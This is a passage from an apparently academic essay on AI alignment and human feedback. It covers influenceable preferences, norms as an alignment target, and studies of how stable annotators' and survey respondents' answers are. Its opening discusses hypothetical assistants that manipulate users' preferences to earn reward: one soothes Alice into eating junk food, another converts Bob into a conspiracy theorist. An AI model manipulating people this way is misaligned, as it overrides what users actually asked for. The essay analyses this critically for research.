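Every argument so far treats the person's reflection as independent of the thing being judged. But a chatbot that someone consults every day may change what that person wants, including what they want on reflection. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Suppose the assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction. Instead of helping her eat healthily, it soothes her worries about her health until she eats fast food without guilt. She ends up truly satisfied and approves of what the assistant did, but when she made the original request, she would have been horrified by it.

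To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the standard mathematical model of a decision-making system so that the person's way of scoring outcomes can change, partly because of what the system does. In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the idea at first and scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later showing at +100. If the system's objective is the sum of Bob's scores at the time of each showing, the total is positive by the third one. If the objective uses only Bob's final preferences, the total is positive after one showing, because the converted Bob also approves of his conversion.

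Their comparison covers eight possible objectives, and each has a drawback:

| Whose preferences judge the outcome | Attraction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Whoever lives through the moment judges it | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Hindsight is better informed | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person's at the start | Gives no direct reward for changing them | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
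| Those the person would have developed without the AI | Allows for natural growth | Gives up on the AI helping people grow further |
| Those at each moment, with a ban on altering their course | Rules out influence | May leave the AI almost nothing it can do |
| Those at the present moment, ignoring the future | Removes the reward for long-term schemes | Permits clickbait, which works at once |
| One privileged set, such as coherent extrapolated volition | Works well if the set is right | Somebody has to choose the set |
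| All the preferences the person could come to have, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Harms no version of the person | Often permits only inaction |

Relying on a person's starting preferences can also go badly wrong. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a young man wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into a life he then dislikes and keep him there.

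The second row describes much of current practice. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF resembles it, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. A judgment can therefore be retrospective and still be a first reaction. Waiting longer does not solve the problem if the system keeps influencing the person in the meantime.

We also can't tell good influence from bad using the mathematics alone. Suppose the content is an exercise programme, which Bob dreads now and will later be grateful for. The scores could be exactly the same as before, yet most people would think the system had done him a favour. Carroll and colleagues make the same observation about their example. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know how Bob changed his mind and whether his new view is any good, and the scores include neither.

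Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will shape people's preferences and propose rules for how they may do it. One rule is reflective endorsement, which requires that when the person looks back at the end of the period over everything that happened, their dissatisfaction stays below a set limit. Taken alone, this rule has the weakness of the second row, since both Alice and the converted Bob would approve of the system that changed them. Other rules are supposed to prevent this. Factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences must not grow, which should rule out Bob's conversion. When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open. Another rule limits the system's influence, measured by comparing the person's preferences at each time with those they would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or,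 for teaching, a human tutor.

Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence has gaps. They present one part of it as a cap on the speed of change, but the formula caps the distance from the baseline, so a sudden jump of the maximum permitted size would pass. The formula also compares average expected preferences, so a system that pushed someone left or right on the toss of a coin could count as having no influence. Better formulas could probably fix both problems. The choice of baseline is harder to fix, because someone on course for addiction may need a system that moves them far from where they were heading. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this, and say that alignment remains underdetermined until somebody decides which changes count as improvements.

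The rule about factual error also misses some cases. If a chatbot gradually persuades the woman that family members owe each other blunt honesty, she may come to endorse her angry message without believing anything false. Her actual verdict carries weight because it came from her brother's silence, which the chatbot did not produce. A considered judgment is better evidence about an AI system when the facts, arguments and people behind it are independent of that system. None of the rules in *Constructive Alignment* directly requires this independence.

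### Norms in place of preferences

Perhaps the problem is using preferences as the target at all. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a single score leaves most of these out. Nor can we tell from a score which departures from it are mistakes. They cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a person's behaviour fits the theory that they pursue their preferences imperfectly no better than the absurd theory that they are trying to frustrate them. Preferring the simpler theory doesn't settle which is right. Any method that corrects people's first reactions therefore needs assumptions about what counts as an error, and these must come from something other than behaviour and simplicity.

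Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with norms suited to its social role, which the people with a stake in it negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. We judge human professionals in much the same way. A good doctor follows standards of honesty, consent and care that limit how she may influence her patients, rather than just giving them whatever they ask for or trying to calculate what they would want if they were omniscient. Soothing Alice's worries would violate such standards, however satisfied she ended up.

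This proposal also gives a say to people whom ratings leave out. The woman's brother received the angry message but had no chance to rate the assistant's response. If he has a say in how an assistant should respond when someone is furious with a relative, his interests can count before the message is sent.

But people have to judge the norms too, and they can do so hastily or after thought. A person who is asked in passing whether an assistant should be supportive will probably say yes, but may answer differently after reading the woman's exchange and hearing from her brother. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that people contest such standards, and they favour agreement among those affected over adding up preferences. People normally have to hear one another's reasons to reach agreement, so considered judgments matter at least as much for choosing norms as for rating individual answers.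 Judging norms has the advantage that people would deliberate about a general rule before any flattering reply could win them over.

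## How stable are people's answers, and does stability show reflection?

Developers usually ask people only once, whether they want judgments of individual answers or of general norms. Some of the best evidence on how people answer when asked again comes from kidney allocation, where the stakes are much higher than in choosing a chatbot's tone. In two experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, people chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs, with the patients swapped left to right and their characteristics reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The results cover 19 people in the first experiment and 52 in the second.

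When nearly everyone favoured the same patient, people repeated their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the pairs that divided participants, they departed from it 10% to 18% of the time according to the abstract, though the averages for individual pairs run from 10% to 14%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second experiment gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. Few of the changes can have been accidental, because participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

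Keswani and colleagues used a similar design in their kidney study, with 404 people and three to five sessions usually about two days apart. They described each patient by eight characteristics, including years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes, and showed six repeated pairs of patients twice per session. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. People were most consistent when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient.

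Both teams report these results as response stability, and the percentages are easy to misread. If someone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, any two of their answers will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The "usual" answer is the one the person gave more often, so someone who tossed a coin every time would still average about 66% stability over six answers. That is 34% instability, so an instability of 20% is closer to guesswork than it sounds.

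A flip rate is the probability that an answer departs at random from the judgment a person holds. These figures are flip rates only if each person holds one judgment throughout and departs from it by chance alone.

### Close calls

Boerstler and colleagues looked for causes of the changes. Haste does not seem to be one, because on the divisive pairs in the second experiment, people took longer when they gave the answer they gave less often. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual answer. The number of facts people had to compare doesn't seem to matter much either. One of the easy pairs differed on all five characteristics, as the divisive pairs did, and people's answers to it were 99% stable.

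The best explanation for the unstable answers was that some choices were close. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each characteristic, then used those weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. On the divisive pairs, the closer the two patients' scores, the less stable the person's answers (the correlation between the gap in scores and stability was 0.43). Someone who gives two patients similar scores may be indifferent and pick either one, so their answers can change even though their approach hasn't. The researchers point out that the patients would not be indifferent. Close choices also show most precisely where a person draws the line, so a developer who discards unstable answers loses some of the most informative ones.

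Ratings of chatbot answers may follow the same pattern. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT, only one of which drew on stored information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, though it is in the direction the kidney experiments would predict.

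The researchers then tested their reward model on only the "much better" judgments, which made up 291 of the 821 usable ones. This gives steadier data without asking anyone to answer twice, but it leaves out the comparisons people found difficult. A strong preference also may not be a considered one. The woman who liked being told that her angry message was brave might have rated that reply "much better" three days in a row without thinking it over.

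### People who take more into account

The link between considering more characteristics and answering less consistently matters most for weighting. To estimate its size, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and estimated how much each characteristic had influenced them. They then calculated the entropy of these influences,

−Σ *w*ₖ ln *w*ₖ,

where *w*ₖ is characteristic *k*'s share of the total influence. Entropy is zero if only one characteristic matters and about 2.1 if all eight matter equally. After allowing for response time and the difficulty of the choice, each extra unit of entropy went with a fall of 11.7 percentage points in stability. Taken at face value, this means that someone who weighs all eight characteristics equally would be about 16 points less stable than someone who weighs only two.

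Slower answers were also less stable, with stability about 8 points lower at the slow end of the time scale than at the fast end. The researchers scaled response times to each person's own fastest and slowest answers, so this does not show that slower people give less stable answers than quicker people.

If a developer gave more influence to people whose answers were more stable, it could favor those who considered fewer facts. One participant might always choose the patient who has waited longest, ignoring the other seven facts, and so never change his answer. Another might also consider the patients' children, how long each would live and whether the transplant is likely to fail. She would face more close calls and sometimes answer the same question differently, so the developer would give her less influence. The first participant's stability doesn't show whether he thought hard and concluded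 that only waiting time is fair or just wanted to finish quickly.

High entropy doesn't prove careful thought either. If someone clicks at random, a model fitted to their 60 choices will pick up small accidental influences from many characteristics, and the person will seem to be weighing everything. Random clicking also makes answers unstable, so careless participants could produce some of the association between high entropy and unstable answers. The researchers excluded sessions in which people failed an attention check, but these checks were very easy. In one, a patient would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney.

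A second measure helps to separate people who waver on close calls from people whose whole approach changes. For model stability, the researchers took the models fitted to two of a person's sessions, used both to predict choices on 10,000 random pairs of patients, and calculated how far their agreement exceeded chance:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

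If the models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, the score is 0.6. Dividing participants at the median on both measures gives four groups:

| Answers | Fitted model | People | How they chose | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few characteristics, and a narrower focus over time | Learning what matters to them, or getting tired |
| Stable | Changing | 49 | A broader start, then a narrower focus | Learning what matters to them, or getting tired |
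| Changing | Stable | 55 | Many characteristics, with little change over time | Weighing each case carefully, or views not yet formed |
| Changing | Changing | 153 | The most characteristics, with shifting weights | Judging each case afresh, views not yet formed, or noise |

The 153 people in the bottom row give us reason to doubt that people with unstable answers are the careful ones. They used the most characteristics but answered faster than the 55 people in the row above. The 55 are better candidates for careful thinkers, because they kept considering a wide range of facts in much the same way and took longer to answer. Both groups would be marked down if we judged them by response stability alone.

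Model stability is an imperfect way to tell them apart, because a model fitted to one session only roughly captures how someone decides. Boerstler and colleagues simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, and models fitted to different sessions of these participants agreed on only 89% of pairs. The figure for real people was 80%, so the limits of the method could explain more than half of the apparent change.

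Participants who completed all five sessions scored how much each characteristic had influenced them. The scores from people with stable answers matched their choices worst, apparently because they reported caring about several characteristics while their choices depended on few. A stable answer may therefore leave out things that a person believes should count. But this difference was only borderline significant, and it did not appear when participants ranked the characteristics or described their strategy in writing. Also, if someone had clicked at random and then reported that everything mattered, their scores would have matched their choices quite well.

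People with unstable answers can be at a disadvantage even if nobody deliberately gives them less weight. Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each participant's choices, and one standard type of model was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people in the bottom row than for the 147 in the top row. A decision aid built this way would work best for people whose answers are most stable. The researchers want developers to collect people's reasons along with their choices, since developers can't tell from choices alone why someone's answer changed. That seems right, although the experiments with jams and posters suggest that asking for reasons can change what people choose.

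### Inconsistent ratings of AI answers

Kidney allocation at least gives people something to have a view about, whereas much AI feedback concerns routine exchanges. Ghafouri and colleagues, who took the idea of non-attitudes from political surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly, distinguish these and constructed preferences from two further kinds of response. The table gives an example of each, along with the number of cases they found among 44 pairs of conflicting ratings:

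| Kind of response | Example of one person's ratings out of 100 | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly greeting | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the user's words | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
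| Genuine but unsettled preference | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement | 1 | Use it for training |

It is useful to distinguish a weak preference from no preference because averaging a person's repeated answers helps only when there is a preference to find. Someone who chooses one answer over another three times out of four may have a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn.

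The examples come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which contains ratings that 1,500 people gave during 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They rated with a slider that did not show them the number. For harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

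Neither the PRISM nor the PluriHarms dataset systematically repeats questions, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the ratings were at least 15 points apart. By this standard, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

Similar items can still differ, though, which can be a good reason to rate them differently. According to the appendices, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical prompts. Of those 135, only 65 also had identical answers, while the answers in the other 70 differed at least somewhat. An appendix also reports a much higher rate of inconsistency for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs, at the same threshold for similar prompts, and does not explain the gap. Up to four models answered each opening prompt in PRISM, so many of these pairs probably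 compare answers from different models.

The 44 cases in the table avoid this problem, since the prompt, answer and model were all the same. But the researchers selected these cases because the ratings conflicted, so the cases cannot show how often people rate identical answers consistently. The classification depends heavily on the researchers' view of the content. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and other generic remarks as non-attitudes, largely because they could not think of any preference someone might have about such remarks.

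Some of the 44 may not involve a change over time. After the opening turn, participants in PRISM saw two answers from the same model side by side, and several of the examples are clearly from the middle of a conversation, such as a user's thanks for some advice. The annotator may have seen two identical replies at once and moved the sliders apart because the task seemed to call for different ratings. Such ratings would still be poor training data, but they would not show that anyone had changed their mind.

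The 36% figure for PluriHarms has a similar weakness. It comes from only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged that the prompts in three pairs made equivalent requests and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful. Yet the 36% figure includes every large gap between a person's two ratings, even when they rated the more harmful prompt higher, as the researchers thought they should. The appendix implies that about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies are of this kind.

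A stricter count in the same paper includes only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction. That leaves 78 cases, or 11.6%. Some are hard to excuse. For example, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. About a quarter of annotators rated that pair more than 30 points apart.

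### Are consistent raters stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report, using a different measure of consistency, that inconsistent annotators are more lenient about harm. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated the variance of each person's ratings within a theme. They divided this by the variance expected in random sets of the same size drawn from the same person's ratings, and counted a low ratio as consistent. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half.

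No one answered the same question twice for this measure, and prompts on a single theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues generated 11 versions of each original prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. An annotator who distinguishes mild requests from dangerous ones will give more varied ratings within a theme than one who rates the whole theme as dangerous.

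Comparing people with their own baseline solves part of this problem. Someone who rates almost everything at 95 no longer looks consistent for that reason alone, because their ratings also vary little in the random sets. But strict raters can still have an advantage. Suppose Ann and Ben rate the same 20 prompts. Ann gives 10 to the five mildest and 90 to the rest, while Ben gives 90 to the five worst and 10 to the rest. Both apply a clear cut-off, and their ratings are equally spread out overall. If a theme has five prompts, including two of the worst and none of the mildest, Ann rates all five at 90, so her ratio is 0, which is perfectly consistent. Ben gives two 90s and three 10s, so his ratio is about 1.5, which is less consistent than a random set. At least part of the 13-point gap could arise this way, even if the stricter annotators didn't have steadier views or think any harder.

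Both of the paper's main figures for filtering also need correcting. The 13.2-point figure is the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The 18.6% figure for flipped verdicts does not match the appendix either. In the appendix's simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the 18.6%, but the paper does not explain it. The verdicts were also unusually easy to flip, because Li and colleagues had aimed for 64% of the prompts to be near the middle of the harm scale.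 Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators by consistency produces a better reward model.

They tested whether age, race, sex, education, income, politics, religion, social media use or psychological traits predicted a person's inconsistency ratio. None was a statistically significant predictor among 97 annotators in PluriHarms, and the results for PRISM were similar. This is mildly reassuring about whether filtering would silence particular groups, and it means that a developer could not identify inconsistent annotators in advance from their demographic details. But 97 people are too few to rule out small differences, and the inconsistency ratio has the flaws described above. It also measures how much a person's ratings vary, not how far their first answer is from the judgment they would reach after thinking it over.

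A filter can also shift the balance between groups' views when it removes the same proportion of each group. Li and colleagues found that annotators who were more educated, male or liberal tended to rate prompts as less harmful, while those with more experience of online toxicity rated them as more harmful. Annotators' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. Even so, if a developer removes an equal proportion of every group, choosing the more lenient raters, the verdicts will move towards the views of the stricter groups.

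## Do groups differ in how well first answers match later judgments?

Ghafouri and colleagues could not use annotators' traits to predict who would be inconsistent. Political scientists have more evidence. Since the 1950s, they have asked the same people the same policy questions years apart, often in samples of several hundred or more, and have argued about who gives the same answer twice.

Most of this research measures only whether people give the same answer when asked again, which doesn't show whether they would keep that answer after learning more. For example, a man who believes foreign aid takes up a fifth of the budget may tell every interviewer that the government should cut aid, yet change his mind as soon as he sees the true figure.

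### Political knowledge

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse studied Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have produced more change. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on this question and the rest answered more or less at random.

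Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the same pattern could have a different explanation. If the correlation between any two interviews is 0.4, perhaps 40% of people have fixed views and the rest answer at random, or perhaps everyone has a fixed view but the question is so vague that only 40% of the variation in answers comes from those views. Achen favoured the second explanation. When he corrected for this kind of measurement error, people's views looked very stable, and the amount of error was only weakly related to their political sophistication.

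Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder supported him in *The Strength of Issues* (2008). They averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same subject, so that random errors would largely cancel out. The averages were much more stable than single answers, and the correlation between interviews was only about 0.15 higher for people who knew a lot about politics than for those who knew little.

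Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, object that averaging removes random variation from any source, including people who have no view. They also think that earlier researchers measured the wrong kind of knowledge. General tests mostly ask for facts about politics. Freeder and colleagues instead counted the issues on which a person could correctly say which candidate or party stood to the left of the other. Their main example is a US panel from 1972 to 1976, with four questions about taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. The table gives the correlation between people's average answers in the two years:

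| General political knowledge | Correlation | Issues on which they placed the candidates correctly | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.57 | None | 0.36 |
| Second fifth | 0.62 | One | 0.55 |
| Third fifth | 0.60 | Two | 0.54 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.61 | Three | 0.79 |
| Highest fifth | 0.67 | All four | 0.88 |

We can roughly convert these correlations into flip rates, where the flip rate *f* is the probability that a person's answer departs from a fixed judgment. If a question has two equally popular options, each answer correlates with the judgment at 1 − 2*f*, and two answers from the same person correlate with each other at (1 − 2*f*)². The flip rate then falls only from 12% to 9% between the lowest and highest fifths on general knowledge, but from 20% to 3% between people who placed the candidates correctly on no issues and people who did so on all four. These percentages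 are only illustrative, since the correlations come from averages of four questions and some people will really have changed their minds in four years.

This panel shows the sharpest contrast of those Freeder and colleagues analysed. Only 8% of its respondents, a few dozen people, placed the candidates correctly every time. Across six comparisons from American and British panels, using four economic questions, the gap between the top and bottom groups averaged about 0.3 for general knowledge and nearly 0.5 for knowing the candidates' or parties' positions. In a US panel from 1992 to 1996 that used five questions, the two gaps were about equal. General knowledge therefore matters more than the 1970s figures suggest.

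Freeder and colleagues also found that, on most issues, people who knew the positions had stable views only if they also agreed with their own party or candidate. Those who disagreed in the first interview often answered differently in the second. The researchers estimate that only 20% to 40% of the US public has stable views on a typical issue. They think the pattern is best explained by people adopting their party's positions, rather than choosing a party they already agree with, but they do not claim to know. If they are right, a stable answer may show that someone has absorbed a party's doctrine, which does not require reflection.

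Some of the difference in stability between people who agree with their party and people who disagree would appear even if everyone were equally reliable. Imagine 100 party supporters with fixed views, 80 of whom agree with the party, who each give the wrong answer 10% of the time. In the first interview, we would expect 26 to say they disagree: 18 who do and 8 who answered wrongly. In the second interview, we would expect only 17 of those 26, or 65%, to disagree again. Of the 74 who first said they agreed, we would expect 65, or 88%, to agree again. Disagreement is less common than agreement, so a larger share of the recorded disagreements are mistakes. This could explain part of the instability that Freeder and colleagues found among people who disagreed, though probably not all of it.

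### Age, education and class

In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin compared age groups in three US election panels, from 1956–60, 1972–76 and 1980. People aged 66 to 83 answered less consistently over time than people in middle age. Real changes of opinion tend to accumulate from one interview to the next, while random errors do not. Using a model based on this difference, they attributed the drop in consistency to more random error in the oldest people's answers, not to more changes of mind. The youngest adults, by contrast, did change their attitudes more.

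So a young person and an old person could have the same consistency score for different reasons. Averaging several answers from the old person would bring a developer closer to what that person thinks, whereas the young person's earlier answers may be out of date. Neither result measures how far people's answers are from their considered judgments. An 80-year-old, for example, may have thought about a question for decades and still lose track when an interviewer reads out seven options.

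In her master's thesis, *Wavering respondent loyalties* (2010), Leonie van Grootel found no evidence that more educated people gave more stable answers. She analysed data from a Dutch panel whose members were asked each year from 2007 to 2009 how much confidence they had in institutions and how much political influence they felt they had. Political awareness made somewhat more difference than education, but she concluded that random error unrelated to either best explained the instability. The panel's questions may require less specialised knowledge than questions about policy.

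*Social Class Differences in Consumer Choices* (2016) reports that working-class people were more sensitive to other people's choices than middle-class people were. The difference between the first answer people give alone on a screen and the answer they would give in company may therefore be larger for some groups than for others. But the answer given in company isn't necessarily the more considered one.

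### Do people everywhere choose what they like?

Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*, compared students in Mumbai with students in northern California. In one experiment, 178 students rated how much they liked 72 everyday items, such as cups, shirts and umbrellas, on a four-point scale, then rated them all again in the same session. The North Americans gave the same rating 63% of the time and the Indians 60%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers had expected the North Americans' ratings to be more stable. Both percentages are fairly low for ratings repeated so soon, so even simple likes and dislikes are somewhat unsteady.

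In another experiment, 30 students from each country rated 64 items and then made a hypothetical choice of one item from each of 16 sets of four. The North Americans chose the item they had rated highest 73% of the time, compared with 63% for the Indians. Savani and colleagues acknowledge that noisier ratings from the Indian students could produce this gap. In the first experiment, however, ratings were about equally stable in the two countries, so noise is less likely to explain the whole ten points.

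This gap is between what people like and what they choose, not between their first answers and their repeated or considered ones. Savani and colleagues attribute it to different ideas about how a good person acts. In North America, people learn to express their preferences by choosing, while in India they learn to consider what others expect and sometimes to hold their preferences back. In another experiment, Indian students took 4.3 seconds to choose and North Americans took 3.8. An Indian student who passes over his favourite shirt because he can imagine his mother's reaction may have considered more than an American who picks his favourite straight away. A developer that treated the mismatch as carelessness would penalise the student who had thought about someone else.

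*Do You Always Choose What You Like?* (2017) repeated the method with 51 participants in Japan and 42 students at Columbia University. It scored each choice from 1 to 4, with 4 for the item the person had liked best in the set. The Americans averaged 2.94 and the Japanese 2.71. But among the half of participants who saw a drawing of a smiling face and a frowning face beside a question about how hard each choice had been, the averages were 2.88 and 2.89. The comparison is a weak test of national culture, because the samples were small and 18 of the 42 Columbia students were of East or South Asian background. The results do suggest that a trivial change to the screen can affect scores as much as the country does.

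Social cues also don't have the same effect across Asia. Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues (2015) found in *When norms loom larger than the self* that drawing attention to social norms made Indians' choices less consistent with their preferences but did not change Americans' choices. In Japan, the faces had made choices more consistent. A general claim that people from "collectivist" cultures have weaker preferences does not fit both results.

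Research on how people describe themselves gives another reason for caution. *Do You Always Choose What You Like?* describes an experiment by Cousins in which Japanese participants mentioned fewer general traits than Americans when asked "Who are you?", but more when the question specified a setting, such as school. In *Culture and Self-Concept Stability* (2007), Tammy English and Serena Chen found that Asian Americans described themselves less consistently across relationships than European Americans did, but about as consistently over time within a given relationship. If a developer asked such a person for feedback once at work and once at home, the answers might look unstable even if the person would answer consistently within each setting.

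### When the same question means different things

Comparisons between countries also assume that people who hold the same view are equally likely to give each answer to a question, whichever group they belong to. Survey researchers call this measurement invariance.

In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, even though Mexico had recently voted out a party that had governed for seventy years. The researchers also asked the same people to rate how much say several imaginary characters had, including a man without clean water who cannot vote, believes that nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. About 40% of the Chinese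 respondents rated their own say below his. People in the two countries were evidently using the answer options differently, so comparing their raw answers gave the wrong ranking.

Some AI feedback avoids this problem. If an annotator picks the better of two answers, it doesn't matter whether she tends to use the top of a rating scale, because she judges both answers with the same habits. But that tendency matters a great deal if a developer counts every prompt rated above 50 as harmful. Comparisons also don't help when an instruction is clear in English but ambiguous in Hindi. The ambiguity would make Hindi speakers' answers more random, which the developer could mistake for uncertainty about what they wanted. Savani and colleagues reduced this risk by having one student translate their materials into Hindi and another translate them back into English.

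### What would a better-informed group say?

One line of research does try to estimate how far people's answers are from informed ones. The method compares well-informed and poorly informed people who are otherwise alike, and assumes that the poorly informed would answer like the well-informed if they knew as much. A typical model makes the chance that someone supports a policy depend on

*a* + *bx* + *K*(*c* + *dx*),

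where *x* stands for characteristics such as income, sex and religion, and *K* is the person's score on a test of political knowledge, from 0 to 1. The last term lets knowledge push different groups in different directions. After fitting the model to real answers, the researcher sets *K* to 1 for everyone, leaves their other characteristics alone and recalculates their opinions.

A made-up survey on rent control, with 100 renters and 100 homeowners, shows the idea without the statistics:

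| | Well informed | Poorly informed | Support in the survey | Simulated informed support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 20 people, 70% in favour | 80 people, 50% in favour | 54% | 70% |
| Homeowners | 60 people, 30% in favour | 40 people, 40% in favour | 34% | 30% |

The renters' first answers differ from their simulated opinion by 16 points, and the homeowners' by only 4. Using the simulated opinion instead would raise overall support from 44% to 50%. If the simulation were right, using first answers would disadvantage renters, even though each person had one vote.

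*Uninformed Votes* (Larry Bartels, 1996) applied this method to the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the simulated probability if that voter were fully informed. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have among fully informed voters. *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) used policy questions from 1988 and 1992 and found that the public could appear more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed.

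Althaus found in *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* (1996) that poorly informed people chose "no opinion" more often and answered more randomly when they did give an opinion. Well-informed people were also richer on average, so polls could unintentionally give richer people more influence and overstate support for conservative economic policies.

The main objection is that these researchers never observe anyone becoming informed. People who know a lot about politics may also differ from their neighbours in how interested they are, how strongly they identify with a party and what they value. If the researchers leave these traits out of the model, they will attribute the traits' effects to knowledge. Freeder and colleagues' findings strengthen this objection. People who know a lot about politics are more likely to know their party's positions, and they may have adopted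 some of them. Setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum could then simulate a public that is better at following its parties rather than one that makes considered judgments.

Experiments avoid this problem by giving information to people chosen at random. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, showed that specific facts, such as whether the crime rate is rising or how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, changed people's political judgments in ways that general knowledge tests did not capture well. The facts had the largest effect on people who already knew the most about politics, apparently because they could more easily connect a new fact to a policy. On these questions, their first answers were further than other people's from the answers they gave with the relevant fact in front of them. One fact is far less than full information, but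 the experiment measures the effect of information directly, and the difference it found between groups is the opposite of what people usually assume.

Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, used the same respondents to compare the simulations with a Deliberative Poll, which surveys a random sample before and after balanced briefing and discussion. In both, political awareness appeared to have a strong effect in a range of policy areas. This is some evidence that the simulations reflect more than the personalities of well-informed people, but it does not show that the two methods give the same results for which groups would change their views, or by how much.

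### People, topics or the survey?

The largest differences in how consistently people repeat their answers are between those who know a lot about politics and those who know little. In the US panel from 1992 to 1996, answers to a single economic question correlated at 0.22 over four years for the least knowledgeable fifth and 0.49 for the most knowledgeable. By the same rough conversion as before, these correlations correspond to flip rates of 27% and 15%. Averaging 25 questions raised the correlations to 0.52 and 0.86 but did not close the gap between the groups.

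The stability of a person's answers also varies by issue, so 27% shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of certain people. Freeder and colleagues compared each person's answers on issues where they could place the candidates or parties with their answers on issues where they couldn't. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side of an issue when they knew the positions. Stable characteristics such as sex or general attentiveness can't explain this difference, because each person is compared with themselves. On abortion and a few other easily understood issues, answers were fairly stable even among people who didn't know where the parties stood. An annotator may therefore give steady answers about abortion and nearly random ones about industrial policy, and a single reliability score would misdescribe both.

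The age differences look more like a property of the people answering, though shorter questions might reduce them. The cultural differences are less well established, because Indian and North American students repeated their ratings about equally often, and the gap between Japanese and American choices disappeared when the screen included two drawn faces.

Except for those from the simulations, the experiments with facts and the Deliberative Poll, these figures describe how people's answers vary when nobody has given them new information or arguments. They are evidence that some groups give noisier answers on some topics, but not that those groups' first answers are further from what they would conclude after careful thought. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same people from a first answer to a considered one and compare the size and direction of the change across groups,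 as some studies of organised discussion have done for people with different levels of education.

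## What do aggregation rules do with unstable answers?

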